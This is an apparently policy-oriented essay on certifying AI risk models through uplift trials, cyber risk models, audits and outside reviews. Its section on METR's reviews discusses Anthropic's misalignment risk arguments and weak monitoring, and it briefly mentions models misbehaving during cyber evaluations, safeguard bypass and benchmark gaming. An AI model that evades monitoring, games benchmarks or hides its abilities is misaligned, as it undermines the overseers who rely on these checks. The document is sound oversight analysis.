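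Human uplift trials come closest to measuring the hazard itself. Researchers give one group an AI system and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do. These trials are slow and expensive, and developers may have released several newer models by the time the results appear. Most published trials have tested only planning or finding information, not laboratory work.

Developers also use expert red teaming, in which specialists work with a model and judge whether its help would matter to an attacker. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests, all for biology.

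### From test results to a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic already treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached it. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise.

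Anthropic relied mostly on experts rather than on any single score. These experts found the model's strategic judgement, original ideas and technical advice inadequate. Only three experts gave feedback on its help with chemical weapons. If a quarter of all qualified experts would have obtained dangerous help from the model, the chance that three picked at random would all fail to obtain it is 0.75³, or about 42%.

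Automated tests can also underestimate a model's ability. In one biological design task, Anthropic gave human participants two to three hours and Mythos 5.1 a budget of one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. A specialist's wages for the same task would be several times that. A low score might therefore reflect a small budget rather than a lack of ability. Testers could check by raising the budget and seeing whether the score rises.

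According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the risk chapter in the April card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy bases these decisions less on whether a model passes or fails a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes revisions to the company's thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic may have good reasons for the revisions, but it sets the thresholds used to judge its own models.

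Evidence from outside the planned tests can also change risk estimates. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It did so because it was more uncertain after incidents involving its models' behavior during cyber evaluations.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

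*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published test of whether AI models' scores on written tests predict how much practical help they give. In the summer of 2025, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

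Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

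The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance as success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | P-value |
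|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants who completed the study | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but nine successes are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large reduction in success and a large increase. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. That ratio, about 2.1, is well inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the uplift they had assumed.

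Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results are somewhat more favorable to AI. Its users grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The p-value of 0.025 for growing cells is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one of several tasks and leaves out the 25 people who did not complete the study.

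After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit suggests that the AI models did not multiply a novice's chances on a typical task by five or ten. But that limit applies to single tasks, and if AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.42 in each of three tasks, and success in one did not affect the others, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9.

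### Why high scores did not bring more success

The researchers chose the AI models for their high scores on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Götting and colleagues, who introduced that test in 2025, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Novices in the trial could use o3 but still rarely completed the core tasks.

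Part of the explanation may be that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants also had trouble getting what they needed from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. AI users asked for materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

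The novices' lack of skill with AI may also have affected the results. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Better training might have helped, although people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

Written tests may still be useful. The trial showed that a high score does not guarantee a large uplift, but it could not show whether uplift rises with scores, because it compared people with and without AI, not people using stronger and weaker models. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models and see whether the novices do better.

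The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. But they also gave participants a working laboratory and made some tasks simpler than they would be in practice, so passing every task would not have shown that a participant could make a dangerous virus alone.

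### A risk model for cyber attacks

A trial like this measures one step between an AI system and harm, while a risk model tries to cover every step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They object that thresholds measure what an AI system can do rather than the resulting risk, so nobody can tell from them how much a safeguard reduces that risk.

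Each model multiplies four factors, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts by each group a year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $10m | $32.4m |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples. The result is a yearly average, like a hurricane model's loss cost.

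The researchers first estimate the four factors for attacks without AI. They use police and government data, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from the years before attackers made much use of AI. An expert then reviews each model.

They estimate the chance of success by breaking an attack into stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and assuming the attacker must succeed at every stage. In the invented example, four stages with chances of 40%, 50%, 40% and 25% would give the 2% in the table. If AI raised the chance at the last stage to 37.5%, the overall chance would rise to 3%. The assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but real attackers can sometimes get around a stage that fails.

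The researchers use benchmark scores when they add AI to the risk model. They considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, many because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for grading. They kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

The researchers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and measure an AI system's ability by the hardest task it can solve. For Cybench, a task's difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Experts then estimate each factor in the risk model for attackers whose AI can solve tasks up to a given level. They might judge that an AI system able to solve a certain puzzle would raise an attacker's chance of success at one stage from 25% to 37.5%.

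Nobody has measured that relationship. The benchmark provides the first number and the expert estimates the second, much as a hurricane modeller with no damage data might ask an engineer how a house would stand up to a given wind. The gap is widest where no suitable benchmark exists. Murray and colleagues found none for tricking people into revealing passwords, so they had to assume that scores on technical tasks give some indication of that skill too.

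### Human experts and simulated ones

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, with ranges, for one of the nine scenarios, then discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used AI models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

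The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is understandable, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no obvious limit. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI systems.

The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but often much lower estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities. They were also more confident, especially about very capable AI. A narrow range of estimates from simulated experts is not evidence that the risk is well understood, because they may share the same training data and mistakes.

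In seven of the nine scenarios, the models implied that the best AI systems of the time increased expected damage. They implied much greater damage if AI could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that critics could point to exactly what they disputed, which is harder with a verdict such as "moderate risk".

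The results also depend on the researchers' assumption that criminals can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have a modified version without any. This assumption would overstate the risk from a well-protected system.

Another limitation is that AI systems can become too capable for a benchmark to measure. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in 2024, and a Claude 4.5 model solved about 60% in 2025. Once an AI system can solve the hardest task, the method assigns the same risk to every stronger system until the researchers add harder tasks and ask the experts again.

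### Reporting standards

Outsiders cannot judge a proxy if the developer publishes only a score. They need to know what the test contained, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision to release the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting this information, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks.

Twenty-three experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society were consulted on the standard. It includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers. Outsiders can use the standard to grade a published report on whether it gives enough detail to assess a test's rigor.

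With this standard, a reader could notice that a model had a small budget or that only three experts had tested it. But a developer could perfectly report a test that predicts little about harm. For example, a full report of o3's virology score would not have shown that novices would find YouTube more useful.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

The other main check is outside review of a developer's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report covering AI systems that automate research. After seeing some non-public material, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

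*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the August report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

Anthropic makes its case in eight main claims. It says, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed) and that serious hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It also says that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This is an AI risk model expressed mostly in words, and its result depends on the probabilities those words stand for.

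Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has such hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that it could do harm unnoticed, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.08%. If a more capable model could certainly do harm unnoticed, the risk would rise tenfold, to 0.8%, even if the other two probabilities stayed the same.

METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less trust in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the same argument might not work for the successors to the models of July 2026.

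Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments. The published criticism is good evidence that Anthropic did not suppress this review. But if a developer with a right of veto blocked a review entirely, outsiders might not know that the review had taken place.

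### More access, but less public evidence

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but they found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. So even with much better access, reviewers could agree with a developer about the overall risk and still doubt its decision about a threshold.

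The public could see much less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

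This is better than an unexplained verdict, but readers must trust METR's judgement, which matters a great deal on this subject. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another evaluator might have read the same evidence differently, and outsiders could not tell which reading was better.

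Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and because developers rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. A good score on an alignment benchmark may not help, because it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

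## Applying the certification steps to an AI risk model

Most of Florida's review concerns how a modeller built and ran a hurricane model, and only part of it depends on past losses. An AI risk model could therefore go through much of the same review, although passing would be weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

No one appears to have published a plan for reviewing AI risk models the way Florida reviews catastrophe models. The comparison below is original analysis, except for ideas credited to named authors.

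| Florida's step | AI version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Rules for choosing scenarios, defining harm and using test scores | In part |
| Disclosure | Test conditions, expert estimates and assumptions | Whole, with dangerous details kept confidential |
| Supervised runs | Auditors run the AI hazard proxy and the risk calculation | In part |
| Joint sensitivity tests | Auditors vary all the inputs together | Whole |
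| Logical relationships | Estimated harm must move in the right direction when ability or safeguards change | Whole |
| Comparison with outcomes | Predictions against uplift trials and records of common crimes | In part for frequent harms, not at all for the worst ones |
| Change control | A new review when the AI system, its tools or its safeguards change | In part |
| Expiry | Approval ends on a date, or earlier if a stated condition fails | Whole, with shorter terms |

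### Standards for choosing the disasters

Reviewers in Florida can check a hurricane model's event set against the record of storms since 1900. AI modellers have no comparable record, so someone has to imagine possible disasters before estimating how often each would occur.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal closest to catastrophe modelling. Teams of writers would produce detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating the process would gradually fill in what the paper calls the "catastrophic event space", which is much like an event set. The mathematics also resembles a catastrophe model's. In both, disasters occur at random and their losses add up.

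Carpenter and colleagues' precedent is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. In 2024 insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out what they would owe. But the instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote required only loss estimates. They also want underwriters to estimate the probability of such an attack, which is much harder.

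They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent. This is sensible, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster sound plausible may overestimate its probability.

A standard could require modellers to explain which disasters they left out, though it couldn't guarantee a complete list. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 possible cyber scenarios in its example. It then narrows the list using past attacks, plausibility and how AI might help attackers. The team's published cyber models cover nine scenarios, so an auditor could ask why the hundreds of others were left out.

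Standards would also have to specify the unit of harm and the time period, such as dollars of damage over the next 12 months. Otherwise nobody could compare two modellers' results.

### Disclosure and supervised runs

An AI modeller could disclose as much as a hurricane modeller does. It would publish the kind of task, the tools, the spending limit and the number of attempts for each test, and the range and reasons for each expert estimate. It could keep dangerous details, such as laboratory methods for making a virus, out of public documents, as hurricane modellers do with trade secrets in Florida, but still show them to the auditors.

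Supervised runs are harder to adapt. Auditors could easily rerun the risk calculation, but the proxy has a problem that hurricane models do not. A developer usually benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the easiest way to get one is to put little effort into the test. Murray and colleagues call this under-elicitation in their methodology paper. A score that is too low would lower the estimates in every risk model that uses it, and they expect the probability of this error to matter more than any other input.

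Auditors would therefore need to choose the spending limit themselves, try better prompts and tools, and see whether the score rises. Solving a task shows that the AI system has that ability, but failing shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed within that spending limit.

Expert estimates are also a problem because auditors cannot rerun an expert's judgement like code. They could instead test the people who check the estimates. Before relying on a cybersecurity expert's review, Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of the 12 probabilities with false ones and wrote false reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who notices only 70% of such changes would still catch all three about a third of the time.

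### Joint sensitivity tests on an invented model

The sensitivity and uncertainty tests behind Florida's Form S-6 carry over whole, because they need only a model and a range for each input. Suppose an AI risk model calculates yearly harm as follows:

Yearly harm = attempts × base success rate × uplift × loss per success

Uplift here is the factor by which AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success. The base success rate is fixed at 5%, so it adds no uncertainty. All figures are invented.

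| Input | Range | Highest value ÷ lowest | Share of variance in log harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 to 20 | 10 | 18% |
| Uplift | 1 to 5 | 5 | 9% |
| Loss per success | $0.1bn to $10bn | 100 | 73% |

The inputs are independent and spread evenly on a log scale. A loss between $0.1bn and $1bn, for example, is as likely as one between $1bn and $10bn. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the variance of log harm is the sum of the variances of the logged inputs.

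The variance of an evenly spread input is one-twelfth of the square of its width. In powers of ten, the widths are 1 for attempts, 0.70 for uplift and 2 for loss. Their squares are 1, 0.49 and 4, which add up to 5.49. Dividing each square by that total gives the shares in the table.

The model's middle estimate of harm is about $0.7bn a year, with a 90% range from $56m to $8.9bn. If a certifier studied the uplift proxy and established that uplift is exactly 2.24, the middle of its range, the range for harm would narrow only to between $63m and $8.0bn. If the certifier instead established that each success costs $1bn, the range for harm would narrow to between $184m and $2.7bn.

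Certifying the uplift proxy alone would therefore leave most of the uncertainty untouched, although this depends on the ranges.

| Change to the ranges | Attempts | Uplift | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% | 73% |
| Uplift of 1 to 20 | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Loss of $0.5bn to $2bn | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Uplift of 1 to 20 and loss of $0.5bn to $2bn | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Attempts of 1 to 100 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
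| Loss of $0.1bn to $1,000bn | 6% | 3% | 91% |

At a base rate of 5%, the highest possible uplift in this model is 20, because every attempt would then succeed. Uplift matters most when it is very uncertain but the damage is fairly predictable, as it might be for attacks on one well-studied type of target. A certified proxy would be most useful in such cases.

Certification would be least useful for the largest disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurance can cover losses only up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and lists the collapse of critical infrastructure among the risks beyond that limit. If the loss range is extended to $1 trillion to include such events, uplift accounts for only 3% of the variance.

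Because the ranges matter so much, the certifier should supply them where it can, as Florida does for most inputs on Form S-6, and otherwise ask for evidence.

The shares also depend on the unit. In dollars instead of logarithms, and with the original ranges, attempts account for 14%, uplift for 7%, loss for 45% and interactions for the other 34%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because attackers may try more often when AI makes success more likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet link the number of attackers to the chance of success. If log attempts and log uplift had a correlation of 0.5 in the invented model, knowing the uplift would remove about 23% of the variance instead of 9%, because uplift would also help predict attempts.

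In their actual cyber models, Murray and colleagues fixed one factor at a time and measured how much the distribution of total harm changed. They concluded that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Certifying a benchmark that informs only one of these factors would leave much of the uncertainty in those models too.

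### Logical relationships

Tests of logical relationships take little work and don't require data from past disasters. Estimated harm should not fall when an AI system can do more, or rise when its safeguards improve. A larger spending limit should not lower a test score by more than chance would explain.

Such tests would have found an inconsistency in the cyber models. For some factors, the AI models simulating experts predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task. Murray and colleagues had told them to assume that the more able system could also do all the easier tasks, so its uplift should never have been lower. One possible explanation is that the researchers ranked the tasks in the wrong order.

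The human experts' estimates rose with task difficulty, as they should. However, the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers in order. An auditor could show experts the tasks separately and in random order to see whether their estimates still rise with difficulty.

Two of the nine models, covering state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, also implied that the AI systems of the time would reduce expected damage. This is odd, because attackers who find AI unhelpful can stop using it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which can lower the average by cutting off the highest values.

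Suppose that without AI an attack is equally likely to cost $1m, $2m or $12m, and with AI it is equally likely to cost $2m, $3m or $4m. The middle value rises from $2m to $3m, but the average falls from $5m to $3m. A certifier should ask the modeller whether the fall in the average reflects a real effect of AI or only a change in how experts expressed their uncertainty.

### Comparison with outcomes

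Past outcomes can test an AI risk model only for harms that happen often. The methodology paper gives the example of double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files, steal the data, and threaten to publish it if the victim doesn't pay. One of the risk models predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more of these attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think security companies should be able to detect an increase that large.

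The test's results would be hard to interpret. The ransomware group Cl0p, once well known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without encrypting it. If other groups did the same, the number of double-extortion attacks might fall even if AI made every group more effective.

The records are also incomplete. Criminals mostly reveal successful attacks, and victims often hide them. If investigators know of 100 successes but not whether there were 1,000 attempts or 10,000, the success rate could be 10% or 1%.

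Uplift trials avoid some of these problems because random assignment separates the effect of AI from other trends. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before the results of cyber uplift trials are known. A certifier could require this to stop modellers from adjusting their models to fit the results.

But the trials would need to be large. If success rose from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is more than five times as many as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

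This step does not work for the worst harms. Four years without an AI catastrophe would exclude only rates above 0.75 catastrophes a year at the 95% confidence level, by the rule of three. Even that assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely while AI systems are improving.

### Change control and expiry

The Florida Commission's acceptance letter covers one version of a model, run on named software platforms with particular settings. A certificate for an AI system would need to be at least as specific. The same AI model may be able to do more harm with internet access, a larger spending limit or weaker safeguards, so the certificate should specify all three conditions.

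Florida's limit of a 1% change in loss costs would not work for test scores, because they vary by chance. If an AI system has a 60% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of nearly eight percentage points. A certifier would do better to require a new review after changes such as further training, new tools or the removal of a safeguard. It could also treat a score change larger than chance would explain as a warning.

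Another Florida rule would be easy to apply to AI. A modeller that finds an error in its hurricane model must also report it for its flood model if the flood model is likely to have the same error. Similarly, an AI developer that discovers it gave a system too little time on cyber tests should have to check its biology tests for the same mistake.

Approval should also expire much sooner than it does in Florida. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically if an important one stops being true. For example, a finding that criminals cannot bypass a safeguard would lapse when someone publishes a reliable way to do so.

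An expiry date would still be useful, because an assumption could fail without anyone noticing. Data on attacks without AI would need an expiry date too. Murray and colleagues caution that cybercrime data more than a year old may not reflect the current situation, though they often had to use older data.

### Objections and replies

AI risk models have no record of the worst losses to draw on, so critics could object that certifying them is pointless. Hurricane modellers also lack good data on 1-in-200-year losses, but they can extrapolate from 75 landfalls and the physics of storms. AI modellers have to rely much more on opinion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) accepts this for now, and points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear engineers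 also have failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, so the comparison has limits. A certifier could still check the steps that researchers can measure, and refuse to endorse the final estimate of harm.

Attackers also adapt. If AI doubles their chance of success and they respond by making twice as many attempts, harm quadruples, but a model with a fixed number of attempts would predict only a doubling. Defenders may improve too, which the cyber models leave out. A certifier can reduce the problem by requiring results for several possible responses and stating which ones it examined. But it cannot know which response attackers will choose, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. This objection is weaker for accidents, where nobody is trying to get around the safeguards.

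Florida's timetable would be too slow to apply unchanged to AI. A review takes at least six months from submission to vote, while Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September. A certifier could instead approve the testing method for a year and run the tests on each new system.

The cyber risk models suit this arrangement because a new AI system needs only a new score, not a new panel of experts, who may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. The estimates would still become outdated as defenses changed, so approval of the method would also have to expire.

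AI systems may also behave differently in use than in tests, so a certifier should limit any finding about behavior to the conditions it tested.

The most serious objection is that a certificate would create false confidence. Politicians and customers might remember that an official body had approved an AI system and forget that it had checked only one test. Developers might also concentrate on whatever the certificate measured. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, favors using insurers to regulate AI developers. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also reports critics' evidence that insurers in other fields have encouraged "box-checking exercises" to avoid liability.

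Certificates would be clearer if they stated the limits of each finding. In the invented model, the certifier could note beside its finding on uplift that this input accounts for 9% of the variance. It could also state how much it had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose. Auditors at the lower levels depend more on information from the company, while those at the highest level could rule out significant deception. The researchers place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

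Even a clear certificate could mislead people who never read it. If a certifier expects the public to treat any approval as proof of safety, it may do better to publish an audit report without a pass-or-fail verdict.

### Findings that evidence could support

Florida issues one broad finding about each model, but a certifier of AI risk models could choose from several narrower ones. The table ranks these from weakest to strongest by how much each would establish about actual harm.

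| Rank | Finding | Evidence needed | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer ran the proxy as described | Test records and a supervised run | Yes |
| 2 | The risk model's results follow from its stated assumptions | A rerun of the calculation, with sensitivity and logical tests | Yes |
| 3 | Independent testers with a stated budget could not raise the score significantly | Tests with better prompts, tools and more computing time | Yes, if the testers have enough access |
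| 4 | The score rises with measured uplift | Trials that compare several AI systems with different scores | Not from the trials described here |
| 5 | The risk model correctly predicted changes in common harms | Predictions registered before the outcomes | Perhaps in a few years, for crimes such as ransomware |
| 6 | The estimate of catastrophic harm is accurate | Many past catastrophes, or a theory that has passed other demanding tests | No |

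The finding that a developer ran a proxy as described is useful because it helps rule out mistakes in how the test was run. In 2025, Verisk had to correct four of its Florida forms because it had used the wrong historical storms. A similar mistake in an AI test could affect a decision to release a system.

Evidence that scores rise with uplift would be far more valuable. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use AI systems with low, medium and high scores, then see whether the novices' success in the laboratory rose with the score. Even a clear result would apply only to the tasks, users and range of scores in the trial, so a certifier could not assume that the pattern held for a system that scored higher than any tested.

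A correct prediction about ransomware would be stronger evidence because it would test the whole calculation against real harm. It would still provide little evidence about a biological attack, which involves different skills and losses.

Florida's acceptance letter describes a hurricane model as "sufficiently accurate and reliable" for estimating losses in rate filings. The equivalent for AI would be a finding that an estimate of catastrophic harm is accurate. For now, a certifier should not make that finding, even for an AI risk model that passed every other test.

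## Who could certify AI risk models, and with what legal force

The Florida Commission's findings matter because an insurer cannot use a hurricane model to justify its prices unless the Commission has accepted it, so a modeller without approval loses customers. AI developers do not need similar approval of their risk estimates to sell their systems. As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require certification of AI risk models, although governments, auditors and insurers have begun to check AI systems and companies' safety controls.

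### Four possible certifiers

| Certifier | Independence | Access | Expertise | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | No income from developers, but open to political pressure | Voluntary now, though Congress could require it | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks | Could block a release, if the law allowed |
| Licensed private verifiers | Depends on the license and on who picks and pays them | Set by law | Can recruit specialists, who are scarce | A bad finding can lead the regulator to act |
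| Auditors hired by developers | Weak, because the client can replace them | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on company controls, less so on AI | A bad report, with no automatic legal effect |
| Insurers | Their own money is at stake, but they compete for customers | Whatever applicants disclose | Strong on pricing, with few AI losses to learn from | A higher price, an exclusion or a refusal |

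The US government already examines some AI systems before release. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework for vetting the most advanced ones for national security risks for up to a month (Newsday, 2026), but developers may decline. In September, advocacy groups urged the President to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether two developers faced the same test. In Florida, catastrophe modellers see the standards about a year before they submit their models.

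Government evaluators also answer to politicians. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. After restrictions like these, a developer might doubt that an official verdict on its risk model was purely technical.

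A developer that hires its own auditor can shop around for approval. Suppose a company's controls are weak enough that each auditor has a 70% chance of rejecting them. If the company can consult five auditors without disclosing it, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one would approve is 83%. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors or by making developers disclose every firm they approach.

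### The White House Accord

The main federal commitment to outside checks relies on auditors of this kind. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

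The companies later agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish.

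The auditors should therefore be in place at least a month before the deadline for the standards. The companies will write these standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether they are strict enough. The Florida Commission also lets modellers help draft its standards, but its own members vote on them.

The accord's layers resemble the way listed American companies check their accounts. But financial auditors work to common standards. Since 2002, a federal oversight board has inspected their work, and the law has barred them from designing a client's financial systems. The accord has no comparable rules on who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai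 runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from rules favoring accredited auditors.

### The bills in Congress

In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits, with the government setting the safety standards. Three proposals in Congress would partly meet these requests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

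The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to check developers. In the July version, a "very large" developer would have to retain one for continuing assessments. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That judgment requires some estimate of the remaining risk, so the verifier would probably have to examine the developer's risk model, even though its finding would be about the company.

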